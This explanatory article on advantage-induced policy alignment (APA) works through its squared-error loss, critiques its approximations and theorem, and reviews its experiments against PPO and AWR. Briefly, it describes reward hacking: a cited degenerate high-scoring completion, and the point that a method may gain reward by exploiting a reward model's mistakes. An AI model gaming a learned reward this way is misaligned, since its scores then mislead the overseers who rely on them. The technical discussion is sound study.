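# Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA): a squared-error alternative to PPO for training language models from human feedback

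## How PPO and advantage-weighted regression train a language model on a reward

Advantage-induced policy alignment (APA) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for the last stage of training a language model, which fits the model to human preferences. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Microsoft proposed APA in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (June 2023). They offered it as a replacement for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for that stage at the time.

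Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follows pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning on a smaller set of good examples. People compare responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its responses score well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, OpenAI, 2019) describes an early version of this method. Labelers picked the best of four texts, and the reward model learned to give that text the highest score. PPO, APA and advantage-weighted regression (AWR), the other method in the comparison, all use a reward model that has already been trained. They differ in the loss they use to update the language model from its scores.

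### Text generation as a decision process

In reinforcement learning, an agent sees a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For a language model, the state s is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. The action a is the next token, a word or piece of a word from a vocabulary of roughly 50,000. The new state is the old text with that token appended, so the transition is deterministic. An episode ends when the model produces its end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The reward model then scores the whole response with a single number, and the tokens before the last one receive no reward.

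The policy π(a | s) is the language model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. The value V(s) of a state is the total reward to expect if the policy writes the rest of the response from there. Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the next token is a. The advantage is the difference:

Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the token is better than the policy's average choice at that point. The advantage averages to zero over the policy's own choices because V is the average of Q.

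Computing an advantage exactly would mean averaging over every possible continuation, so in practice a second network, the value network, learns to predict V(s) at each token. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, showed how to get advantages out of such predictions. Take the error in the value network's prediction at each step, δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), and add up the errors from the current token onwards, with later ones counting for less:

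Â_t = δ_t + (γw)δ_{t+1} + (γw)²δ_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a discount on later rewards. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, current to 2026, that virtually all RLHF code sets γ to 1. The number w, between 0 and 1, is the GAE weight, usually written λ, but λ is used for something else below. Since the reward is zero until the end, δ_t for most tokens is the change in predicted value when that token was added.

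The GAE weight w controls the tradeoff between bias and noise in the advantage estimate. At w = 0, the estimate uses only the next prediction, so it has little noise but includes the value network's errors. At w = 1, it is the reward actually received minus V(s_t), which removes that bias but adds all the randomness of a single continuation. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models. Zhu and colleagues used this estimator for all three algorithms they compared, with a separate value network rather than an extra output on the language model.

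### The objective and its exact solution

A reward model is a fitted approximation, and it can go badly wrong on text unlike the text it learned from. appliedAI, a German AI organisation that reviewed APA in 2023, recalls what Ziegler and colleagues got when they trained on the reward alone. One high-scoring completion read "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily easily!" The usual remedy is a penalty on distance from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over the next token,

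KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

This is zero when p and q agree, and it grows as p puts weight on tokens that q considers unlikely.

The objective involves three versions of the same model. The initial policy π_init is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, the sampling policy π_old wrote the current batch of responses, and π_θ is the model in training, with weights θ. At a single state s, Zhu and colleagues write the goal as

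maximise F = (average of Adv(s, a) over a drawn from π_θ) − λ · KL(π_θ ‖ π_init)

with the advantage measured relative to π_old. The KL coefficient λ sets the price of moving away from the initial policy.

This problem has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra give it. Write p(a) for the probabilities that π_θ assigns at state s. The two terms of F merge into one sum:

F = −λ Σ_a p(a) log( p(a) / (π_init(a | s) · exp(Adv(s, a)/λ)) )

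The denominator inside the logarithm is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to one. Call its total Z(s) = Σ_a π_init(a | s) · exp(Adv(s, a)/λ). Dividing by that total gives a proper distribution, the target policy:

π*(a | s) = π_init(a | s) · exp(Adv(s, a)/λ) / Z(s)

and F becomes λ log Z(s) − λ · KL(p ‖ π*). The term with Z does not depend on p. The KL term is never negative, and it vanishes only when p equals π*. So π* is the best policy at that state: the initial policy, with each token's probability scaled up or down by the exponential of its advantage.

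In this invented example, a smaller λ makes the same advantages change the probabilities more. Suppose three tokens have initial probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and advantages +0.1, 0 and −0.25. With λ = 1, the target probabilities are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, close to the initial ones, and Z is 1.01. With λ = 0.1, Z is 1.68 and the target probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, which nearly eliminates the worst token.

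The target π* applies to only one round of training. Each round generates a batch and updates the model on it. The updated model then becomes the new π_old, which changes the advantages and therefore π*. The loss determines how each update moves the model toward π*.

### PPO

PPO takes gradient steps towards higher advantage rather than using the formula for π*, and it limits those steps in two separate ways. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI designed it for simulated robots and Atari games and described it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

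Each round starts with π_old writing a batch of responses. The reward model scores them and the value network supplies an advantage estimate Â for every token. Generating text is slow, so it pays to take several gradient steps on the same batch. After one step, though, the model in training is no longer the model that wrote the text. PPO corrects for the mismatch by weighting each token with the ratio

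ρ = π_θ(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

which equals 1 at the start of the round. With this weight, an average over tokens from π_old gives the average that tokens from π_θ would have given.

Nothing so far stops ρ from running off to extreme values, and a few steps on one batch can wreck the policy. Hence the clipping:

L_PPO = −(average over the batch of min( ρ·Â, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Â ))

Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2. With this setting, training raises the probability of a token with positive advantage until ρ passes 1.2, where the loss goes flat and the token contributes no more gradient for this batch. For a token with negative advantage, the loss goes flat once ρ drops below 0.8. The minimum matters when ρ has moved in the wrong direction, for example when a token with positive advantage has become much less likely. The unclipped term is then the smaller one, so the gradient remains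 and can reverse the change. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping or any other restraint.

Clipping limits how far one batch can move the model. It does nothing about the total distance from π_init, which can build up over thousands of batches. (The 2017 paper also tests a KL penalty, but one towards π_old.) Ziegler and colleagues handled the total distance by changing the reward. For a prompt x and response y they trained on

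R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ log( π_θ(y | x) / π_init(y | x) )

where r is the reward model's score. The logarithm splits into a sum over tokens, so PPO implementations usually charge each token its own share of the penalty and give the last token the score as well. The penalised rewards then go through advantage estimation. The penalty therefore reaches the PPO loss only through Â, after the value network has had its say, whereas in the objective F it stands as a term of its own.

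How large should λ be? Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same λ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the initial model. So in some experiments they fixed the distance instead and let λ adjust:

e = clip( (KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 ), then λ ← λ(1 + 0.1e)

The controller raises λ when the KL is above the target and lowers it when the KL is below. Each adjustment changes λ by at most 2 per cent, so if the model changes quickly, the KL can stay above the target for a while. Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 10 nats (the unit for KL computed with natural logarithms) when training for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description. Zhu and colleagues used the same controller for their PPO runs. On their StackExchange data, λ started at 0.1 and the target was 6.

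A PPO user must set many hyperparameters: the clipping range for the ratio, often another clipping range for the value estimates, the controller's starting λ and its target, the number of passes over each batch, and the weight of the value network's loss. Zhu and colleagues consider the two clipping ranges and the controller's coefficients drawbacks of PPO, and note that clipping also biases the estimate.

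He, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that the two restraints interfere with each other, because the model has to stay near both π_old and π_init, and the region near both shrinks as π_old moves away from π_init during training. When they put explicit KL penalties towards both models into the advantage estimate and dropped the clipping, a judge model preferred the result to standard PPO 58.5 per cent of the time on a helpfulness task. Lambert points out that many language-model runs take only one gradient step per batch. In those runs ρ stays at 1 and clipping has no effect, so the conflict arises only in runs that reuse their batches. The PPO runs in the APA paper did reuse them, with two passes over each batch on its main dialogue data.

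In 2023, Zhu and colleagues argued that PPO training is unstable, collapses to near-deterministic output, and gains little reward per generated response. These complaints motivated APA, and the 2019 work by Ziegler and colleagues gives some independent support for the first and third. The scatter between seeds is one sign of instability. Because they had a small model and a known reward, they could also estimate the best achievable reward from the whole-response version of π*, by sampling many continuations from the initial model and reweighting them. After 2 million training continuations, PPO was still well short of that optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap.

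PPO is now one of several methods for training language models on a reward. In his current account, Lambert discusses it alongside REINFORCE-style methods and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is especially popular for training reasoning models. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio but drops the value network, and computes advantages by comparing several responses to the same prompt.

### Advantage-weighted regression

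AWR starts from the formula for π* and treats it as something to imitate. A real network cannot be set to π* by hand, so the method looks for the π_θ that is closest to it in KL divergence. At one state,

KL(π* ‖ π_θ) = −Σ_a (π_init(a | s) / Z(s)) · exp(Adv(s, a)/λ) · log π_θ(a | s) + constant

The sum is an average over tokens drawn from π_init, but the tokens at hand came from π_old. Zhu and colleagues describe AWR as three changes to this expression. It puts π_old in place of π_init, so that the fresh samples can stand in for the sum. It averages over all the states that π_old visited. And it sets Z(s) to 1, which in AWR alters only how much each state counts. What remains is

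L_AWR = −(average over the batch of exp(Adv(s, a)/λ) · log π_θ(a | s))

Advantage-weighted regression is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own output, with a weight on each token. Unlike PPO, it uses no probability ratio and doesn't clip the objective. The weights are always positive, so training pushes up even bad tokens, though less strongly, and they lose probability only because better tokens gain more. The exponential also makes the weights sensitive to λ. An advantage of 1 gives a weight of 2.7 when λ is 1 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

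Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, derived a first version of advantage-weighted regression for robot control from expectation-maximization, a standard way of fitting statistical models. Their method weights each action by the exponential of the reward that followed. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, subtracted the value V(s) from that reward, which turns it into an advantage, and reused data from earlier rounds. They report that the subtraction was crucial to performance. They also had to cap the weights because very large ones occasionally made the gradients explode.

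In that 2019 setting, π_old was the natural anchor because a simulated robot starts from a random policy, and there is no reason to stay close to that. The derivation also sets Z to 1 without saying so. appliedAI noticed in its review that Z is present in one line and missing from the next, and the AWR authors acknowledged the slip in private correspondence. appliedAI also believes that Zhu and colleagues were the first to try AWR on language models.

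The choice of anchor matters a great deal for a language model. With a flexible enough network, the policy that minimises the AWR loss is π_old · exp(Adv/λ), normalised, rather than π*. Each later round multiplies the result by another exponential, so after many rounds the model is π_init times a long product of such factors, and no term in the loss keeps it close to π_init. Zhu and colleagues attribute the instability they saw in AWR to this changing anchor. APA restores π_init as the anchor and replaces the KL projection with a squared error between log probabilities.

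## The APA loss, its derivation and its guarantee

To measure the distance to the target policy π*, Zhu and colleagues replace AWR's KL divergence with the squared difference between two log probabilities, the one that the model in training gives a token and the one that π* gives it. Since π* is π_init · exp(Adv/λ) / Z, its logarithm is a plain sum, and the squared difference for token a at state s is

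( log π_θ(a | s) + log Z(s) − Adv(s, a)/λ − log π_init(a | s) )²

They then set Z(s) to 1, which removes log Z(s), and average over the states and tokens that π_old produced:

L_APA = average over the batch of ( log π_θ(a | s) − log π_init(a | s) − Adv(s, a)/λ )²

The loss is zero when every token's log probability equals its value under the initial model plus Adv/λ. With λ = 0.1, a token with an advantage of 0.05 should become e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely as it was under the initial model.

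### The training loop

Each round of APA collects responses, scores and advantages as PPO does, and a frozen copy of the initial model supplies log π_init. The optimizer then takes several gradient steps on L_APA without minimising it fully. The value network trains on the same batch, using a squared-error loss whose target is the network's old prediction plus the estimated advantage. In the main dialogue runs, a batch was 64 responses of at most 128 tokens.

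Unlike PPO's loss, the APA loss contains no ratio between π_θ and π_old, so there is nothing to clip, and λ stays constant instead of being adjusted by a controller. Zhu and colleagues describe λ as the loss's only major hyperparameter.

Expanding the square shows what is left. Multiplied by λ/2, the loss becomes

−(average of Adv · log π_θ) + (λ/2) · (average of (log(π_θ/π_init))²) + constant

The first term raises the log probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with negative advantage. AWR never does the latter directly. The second term penalizes distance from the initial model and, unlike PPO's penalty, is part of the loss itself.

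### A fixed anchor

APA computes its target from π_init in every round, while AWR uses π_old, which changes between rounds. Suppose a token's advantage is 0.1 in each of ten rounds, with λ = 1. Before normalisation, AWR's target for the log ratio of the token's trained probability to its initial probability grows by 0.1 a round and reaches 1.0, which makes the token 2.7 times as likely as it was initially. APA's target for the same log ratio stays at 0.1, which makes the token 1.1 times as likely. In practice the advantage would shrink as the model improved. Once it falls to zero, APA's target for the token returns to its initial probability, while AWR's target keeps the accumulated change.

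### Setting Z to 1

Z(s) is a sum over about 50,000 tokens, and each term requires that token's advantage. A batch usually provides the advantage of only one token per state, the one the model wrote. A sum over whole responses has even more terms, and *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that rare large rewards make estimates of it very noisy.

Zhu and colleagues justify the approximation Z(s) ≈ 1 for small advantages. When x is small, exp(x) is about 1 + x, so Z(s) is about 1 plus the average of Adv/λ over tokens from π_init. Advantages average to zero under π_old, so this average is near zero if π_old is still close to π_init. They also report that the loss fell very slowly at their learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶, and infer that the policy was changing slowly.

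A three-token example, which is not from their paper, puts numbers on this. It takes the first round, when π_old equals π_init.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Advantage | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | |
| APA's target, λ = 1 | 0.553 | 0.271 | 0.181 | 1.005 |
| Exact π*, λ = 1 | 0.550 | 0.270 | 0.180 | 1 |
| APA's target, λ = 0.1 | 1.36 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 1.54 |
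| Exact π*, λ = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1 |

At λ = 1, the approximation is very accurate. At λ = 0.1, the paper's usual setting, Z is 1.54 and the target for the first token is 1.36, which is impossible for a probability. The loss in this example is lowest when the probabilities are about 0.83, 0.10 and 0.07.

The next term in the expansion explains the difference. When the average advantage is zero, Z is roughly 1 plus the average of Adv² divided by 2λ², so the approximation holds when advantages are small compared with λ. Zhu and colleagues state another condition, that |Adv/λ| should be much smaller than |log π_init|, and argue that it usually holds because many tokens have probabilities close to zero. This is the wrong comparison, because the approximation can be poor even when the condition holds. For a one-in-a-million token, |log π_init| is 13.8, so an Adv/λ of 1 easily meets the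 condition, yet exp(1) is 2.72 and the approximation gives 2. They also say that adjusting λ can make Adv/λ small, but that would mean raising λ, and they chose a λ of 0.1 to loosen the constraint.

The reviewer at appliedAI had the same doubt and did not "necessarily see the validity" of the intermediate steps at λ = 0.1. The reviewer thought the real justification was that the algorithm works.

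### Why training can work with the wrong Z

The value of Z has no effect on the average gradient at the start of a round. The derivation is short, though Zhu and colleagues do not give it. At one state, the gradient of the APA loss is

∇L_APA = 2 · (average over a from π_old of ( log(π_θ/π_init) − Adv/λ ) · ∇log π_θ)

and the gradient of the KL-regularised objective F, which APA is meant to maximise, is

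∇F = average over a from π_θ of ( Adv − λ log(π_θ/π_init) ) · ∇log π_θ

When the round starts, π_θ equals π_old, so both averages run over the same distribution and

∇L_APA = −(2/λ) · ∇F

A small gradient step that lowers the APA loss therefore raises F. Putting log Z(s) back would add 2 log Z(s) times the average of ∇log π_θ to the gradient. That average is zero because it equals the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is always 1. In the three-token example at λ = 0.1, the gradient with respect to the network's raw token scores is (−1.0, 0.6, 0.4) with or without the correct Z. On a finite batch, the log Z(s) term doesn't cancel exactly, so a poor value still adds noise.

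Statisticians knew a version of this result before APA. In *VarGrad*, Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020) fitted a model to a distribution with an unknown normaliser by minimising the variance of the log ratio. The normaliser only adds a constant to the log ratio, so it doesn't affect the variance. They proved that half this variance has the same gradient as the KL divergence when the samples come from the current model. The proof holds the sampling distribution fixed while differentiating, as APA does with its batch. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves the corresponding result for a squared log-ratio penalty in language-model training. It adds that the gradient becomes biased when the samples come from an older policy, though generally less so than with two other common estimators.

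After the first gradient step, π_θ is no longer π_old, and the APA gradient differs from ∇F in two ways. One is that ∇F, written as an average over samples from π_old, multiplies each sample by the probability ratio π_θ/π_old, and the APA gradient does not. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) derives the same difference for a related squared loss anchored at the sampling policy. The practical advantage of omitting the ratio is that large changes in probability affect the gradient less. If a token has become 20 times as likely, the ratio would multiply its contribution by 20, whereas in a squared log-ratio loss the change adds only log 20, about 3, to the error. The disadvantage is that a network too limited to match the target exactly may settle on a different approximation of it than optimizing F would give.

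With the correct Z, π* would still minimise the squared error whichever policy generated the samples, as long as they covered every token. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes the squared penalty as the only regulariser that preserves the optimal policy in this way.

The other difference comes from Z. Zhang shows that an error in the normaliser biases the gradient once the model and the sampler differ. For APA, a little algebra turns that bias into a familiar quantity. If L_exact is the loss with the correct Z, then at each state

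L_APA = L_exact + 2 log Z(s) · KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) + constant

When Z is above 1, leaving it out acts as a penalty on distance from the sampling policy. That is why the best compromise in the example gave the first token a probability of 0.83, between its sampling probability of 0.50 and the exact target of 0.88.

The sign can flip in later rounds. Suppose the model reaches that compromise and the Q values stay the same. The advantages, now relative to a better policy, become 0.033, −0.167 and −0.167. Z falls to 0.79, and fully minimising the loss raises the first token's probability to 0.89, slightly past the exact target. A third round brings it back to about 0.875. The distortion fades because training can settle only at a policy where the gradient is zero with π_θ equal to π_old, and the APA gradient and the gradient of F match there. So if training settles, the wrong Z does not change where.

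This argument depends on collecting new data in every round and on changing the model little enough in each round for the process to converge. On a fixed dataset, π_old never moves toward π_θ and the error in Z remains, which may contribute to APA's poor results in that setting. With one update per minibatch, the two passes over 64 responses give 16 updates for the smallest model (batch size 8) and 128 for the 6-billion-parameter model (batch size 1). However, the learning rates were low and only the last two layers were trainable. The slow change that Zhu and colleagues observed is therefore a better defence of their approximation than the small-advantage argument. Slow change within a round keeps the model near π_old, where Z has little effect even if it is not close to 1.

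### Theorem 1

Zhu and colleagues give APA a formal guarantee and contrast it with PPO and AWR, for which they say nobody had yet established convergence. Their Theorem 1 makes these assumptions:

- The d parameters of the model lie in a ball of radius 1, and some setting of them reproduces π* exactly.
- No token's probability, under π_init or any π_θ, is below B₁.
- No advantage is larger than B₂ in absolute value.
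- log π_θ changes by at most L times the distance that the parameters move.

The first conclusion is that a model minimising the loss over unlimited data from π_old equals π* on every state and token that π_old can produce. The second covers a finite batch of n samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model that minimises the loss on the batch has a loss on unlimited data of at most

C · L · (B₂ − log B₁)² · √( d log(nL/δ) / n )

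where C is a universal constant.

The first conclusion does not hold as stated. Its proof substitutes π* into the APA loss and gets zero, but this requires log π* = log π_init + Adv/λ, which is true only if Z(s) = 1. Otherwise the loss at π* is the average of (log Z)². In the three-token example at λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.188 at π* and 0.125 at the compromise policy, so π* is not the minimiser.

The assumption that Z = 1 also matters, because in APA's first round it holds only at states where there is nothing to learn. Zhang shows that when the anchor is the sampling policy and the average advantage is zero, the log normaliser equals the KL divergence from the sampling policy to the target. APA's first round is such a case, since π_old is still π_init, so log Z(s) is zero there only if the target equals the current policy. The proof of the finite-sample bound relies on the same zero loss.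 Putting log Z back into the loss would repair both steps.

The bound also differs between the theorem and its proof. The main text has B₂ where the appendix derives B₂/λ. The appendix is right, because the loss contains Adv/λ. With a vocabulary of 50,000, B₁ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so −log B₁ is at least 10.8. If advantages go up to 1, the squared factor is at least 140 in the main text's version and about 430 in the appendix's version with λ = 0.1. Either way, the bound is too loose to be very informative about a real run. A batch of 64 responses has at most 8,192 tokens, far fewer than the millions of parameters being trained, so the square root alone is well above 1.

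Even with these repairs, the theorem covers a single round and does not show that successive rounds converge. It treats the advantages as fixed and exactly known, but in training a value network estimates them, and they change with every new π_old. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their conclusion, where they claim convergence to π* for a fixed advantage function.

There is also a gap between π* and the best policy for whole responses. Multiply the exact token targets along a response y to prompt x, with no discounting. The advantages add up to the final reward R minus V(x), and the product is

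π_init(y | x) · exp((R − V(x))/λ) / (product of Z(s) over the states visited)

The policy that best trades reward against KL over whole responses is proportional to π_init(y | x) · exp(R/λ). The policy defined by the per-token targets matches it only if the product of the Z values is the same for every response. The two can differ because F includes the KL penalty at the current token but omits the KL that later tokens will add. Zhang also finds this condition on the Z values for targets anchored at the sampling policy.

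One useful part of the theorem still holds. With the correct Z, the target depends only on whether π_old could choose each token, not on how often it did. Zhu and colleagues suggest this may explain APA's sample efficiency, because PPO and AWR need the batch to represent π_old accurately, while APA mainly needs it to cover the tokens that π_old often produces.

### The divergence reading

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues also interpret the loss as a distance between distributions. When π_old is close to π_θ, they write, minimising it is equivalent to minimising

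d = Σ_a π_θ(a | s) · ( log(π_θ(a | s)/π*(a | s)) )²

They call d a new f-divergence, with f(x) = x log²x, and say it is always at least as large as the KL divergence from π_θ to π*. If so, a small APA loss would guarantee a small KL divergence.

The inequality is false in general. The proof uses Cauchy–Schwarz to show that the average of a square is at least the square of the average. This gives d ≥ KL², but the proof leaves out the square and concludes that d ≥ KL. That doesn't follow when KL is between 0 and 1, because KL² is then smaller than KL. For example, with two tokens, π_θ = (0.999999, 0.000001) and π* = (0.9, 0.1), d is about 0.011 while the KL divergence is 0.105, more than nine times as large.

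The name "f-divergence" is also doubtful, because the standard definition requires a convex f, and x log²x is not convex when x is below 1/e, about 0.37. Training does not follow the gradient of d either. The weights in d depend on π_θ, so they contribute to its gradient, whereas the weights in the APA loss come from a fixed batch. Richter and colleagues warn that their gradient identity fails if the weights vary.

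When every token's probability is close to its target, d is about twice the KL divergence, so the reading does little harm. It fails when a model has almost stopped producing a token to which π* gives probability 0.1, because d weights each token by π_θ and so hardly counts the missing one. The APA loss weights tokens by π_old instead, so it can correct such a collapse while π_old still samples the token. Once π_old has collapsed too, the token almost never appears in a batch.

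## What the experiments against PPO and AWR showed

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues compared APA with PPO in seven training setups, and APA reached a higher reward in all of them. They published the results as curves, with no table of final scores, so how much higher is less clear.

### Dialogue data

Three of the seven setups used Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness (HH) data, in which people marked the better of two responses to a prompt. The language models were Pythia models with 125 million, 1 billion and 6 billion parameters, all of which had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter GPT-J trained on the same comparisons. Each algorithm made two passes over each batch of 64 new responses, updated only the last two layers and ran for 20,000 steps. Zhu and colleagues repeated every run with three random seeds and plotted the minimum, mean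 and maximum.

APA reached the highest reward at all three model sizes. PPO's reward dropped abruptly in some runs after the model had moved far from the initial policy, and the drops were worse in the smaller models. APA's KL divergence from the initial policy was similar to or lower than that of the other methods, except at 6 billion parameters, where PPO's was slightly lower.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that PPO was steadier in the larger models because of the smaller batch size, or because a large model can gain reward with less change. Another possible explanation is that the larger models had a lower learning rate and less training data, which left less opportunity for training to become unstable. The learning rate was 8 × 10⁻⁶ for the 125M model and 10⁻⁶ for the 1B and 6B models. If a step is one gradient update, 20,000 steps cover about 80,000 responses for the 125M model, 20,000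 for the 1B model and 10,000 for the 6B model.

AWR was at a disadvantage in these experiments. Its loss exploded at λ = 0.1, so Zhu and colleagues set λ to 1 for AWR and kept 0.1 for APA, which gave AWR a much weaker push to change the model in each round. The AWR loss in the APA paper also lacks the cap that Peng and colleagues had put on the weights. appliedAI was not surprised by AWR's poor results, because the main novelty of the 2019 method was reusing older data, which these runs did not do.

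Later work suggests that advantage weighting can do well on language models with two changes. Dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR), a method from He and colleagues, multiplies AWR's weight by (π_init/π_old)^α, for an α between 0 and 1, and caps the product. The extra factor lowers the weight of responses that have become more likely than they were under the initial model. A cap of 20 worked best, the same value that Peng and colleagues had used. DAR worked well with its equivalent of λ at 0.05 and advantages rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. At that setting the exponential reaches 20 for a response only 0.15 standard deviations above average, so the cap limits the weights of many responses. With α at 0, which removes the initial model from the loss, responses became needlessly long and 8 per cent never produced an end-of-text token. This result independently supports APA's use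 of the initial model as its anchor, although He and colleagues did not test APA.

### StackExchange and the GPT-4 comparison

The revised paper of 2 November 2023 includes an experiment that was not in the June version. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on questions and answers from StackExchange, where users vote on answers. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

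This time they adjusted the settings of the three algorithms until the KL divergences were similar, then compared rewards. APA's reward rose faster and ended higher than PPO's and AWR's, and AWR was unstable to some degree at every setting they tried. They then asked GPT-4 to compare answers from the supervised model, PPO and APA, judging each pair of models separately. GPT-4 preferred APA's answers to those of both other models.

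This is the most convincing of the seven comparisons. Matching the KL means that APA could not have gained reward only by moving further from the initial policy, and GPT-4 was not used in training. However, the comparison covers only one dataset and one base model.

### Summaries and Dolly

Two more setups used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human comparisons of their summaries. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model on the labelled summaries before comparing the methods. They also used a 6-billion-parameter model that had already been fine-tuned this way. A GPT-J model supplied the reward. With two seeds and the default settings of trlX, an open-source library for training from human feedback, APA gained reward faster than PPO and kept a lower KL divergence in both models.

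In the seventh setup, Zhu and colleagues trained Dolly, a 7-billion-parameter model from Databricks, on the HH data, again with two seeds. They had to raise APA's λ from 0.1 to 1 to stabilise training. APA then improved on the original model, while PPO did not. AWR's reward fell immediately, and they left it out of the plot.

A larger λ keeps the model closer to its starting point and makes the approximation Z ≈ 1 more accurate, so it is unclear from the Dolly runs which of these effects helped. The runs do show that λ = 0.1 is not safe for every model.

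### KL control and fixed data

Zhu and colleagues ran their ablations (repeat runs with one ingredient changed) on the smallest model, or the two smallest, with a single seed.

The first experiment compared λ = 0.1 with λ = 1 in APA. The smaller value led to a higher reward and a larger KL divergence, as expected from the loss. Both runs settled, but at different levels.

In the second experiment, PPO without a KL penalty reached a higher reward than APA, but at a much higher KL divergence. With the adaptive KL controller, which started from a coefficient of 0.05, PPO's reward rose and then fell partway through training. Zhu and colleagues say it fell because the model had moved so far from the initial policy that the KL penalty outweighed the reward.

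This is plausible because the controller's increases of up to 2 per cent compound. If the KL stays well above the target, 117 adjustments multiply the coefficient by ten and 233 multiply it by a hundred, so a controller that reacts slowly at first can overshoot badly later. The obvious remedy is a constant coefficient of moderate size. APA uses one, but the ablation includes no PPO run that does, so it is hard to say how much of APA's advantage comes from the squared error and how much from a constant λ.

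In the third ablation, Zhu and colleagues trained the 125M and 1B models only on the existing prompts and responses in the HH dataset, all scored by the reward model. They compared APA and AWR with implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which Snell and colleagues designed in 2022 for learning from fixed data. AWR beat ILQL, and APA failed. None of the three helped much after supervised fine-tuning, and both AWR and ILQL did poorly with the larger model.

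AWR's anchor does not move when the dataset is fixed, so its recovery fits the explanation of its instability elsewhere. APA, by contrast, needs fresh samples. Zhu and colleagues attribute its failure to a mismatch between the responses in the dataset and the text the trained model produces, since the loss does not constrain the model on text outside the dataset.

### What a higher reward is worth

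In every setup, the plotted reward came from the same reward model that the algorithms trained against. The "separate reward model" that the APA paper's abstract describes as the evaluator is separate only from the language model. A method could therefore also score higher by exploiting the reward model's mistakes more effectively.

appliedAI raised this objection in 2023. Its reviewer considered it premature to call APA the new state of the art, since a better score on a learned reward does not guarantee a better model, and asked for tests on standard downstream tasks. The review states that Zhu and colleagues provided no such evaluation. The GPT-4 comparison in the November version answers part of the objection, because it brings in a second judge. It does not measure whether the model became better at reasoning, coding or telling the truth.

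Later results show that reward and ability can diverge widely. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with PPO and tested it on 11 benchmarks, using reward models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. When each reward model was used to pick the best of 16 responses from the model before PPO training, the smaller one raised the average score by 5.8 points and the larger one by 10.3. Using the larger one as the reward for PPO, however, raised the average over all benchmarks only from 62.2 to 62.8.

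The choice of data mattered far more. PPO raised the average score from 56.8 to 57.3 with StackExchange data, to 57.9 with HH data and to 62.2 with UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-written judgements. Zhu and colleagues used data of the first two kinds in five of their seven setups. If a good PPO run on HH data raises the average on a broad set of benchmarks by about one point, a higher reward curve on the same data may correspond to a very small difference in ability.

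### How strong an opponent PPO was

With so few seeds, a single comparison could easily be luck. If APA and PPO were equally good, both of two APA runs would beat both of two PPO runs one time in six, and all three of three APA runs would beat all three PPO runs one time in twenty. Seven results in the same direction make luck an unlikely explanation. A more serious concern is that a shared weakness in the PPO runs would affect several of these results at once.

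Zhu and colleagues mostly kept PPO at the trlX defaults, which follow values that Schulman and colleagues suggested for simulated robots and Atari games. They chose λ for APA and AWR after seeing how the losses behaved, but did no comparable search for PPO outside the StackExchange experiment.

That matters because PPO's performance depends on its settings, and Ivison and colleagues found that tuning the KL coefficient was important. They compared PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the human comparisons directly, without a reward model. On the same five datasets, PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 2.3 higher on safety, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. So PPO can work well on a model more than twice the size of the largest HH model, with some of the same data.

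PPO has also done badly in recent comparisons by other groups. In one of them, He and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, using rewards from a larger model. The table gives the percentage of responses that a judge model preferred to the starting model's, averaged over the three tasks and three seeds. RLOO is a REINFORCE-style method that replaces the value network with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt.

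| Method | Qwen2-7B, judged by GPT-4-Turbo | Qwen2.5-7B, judged by GPT-5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 78.8 | 65.0 |
| RLOO | 83.5 | 76.7 |
| GRPO | 85.2 | 75.2 |
| DAR | 92.4 | 82.6 |

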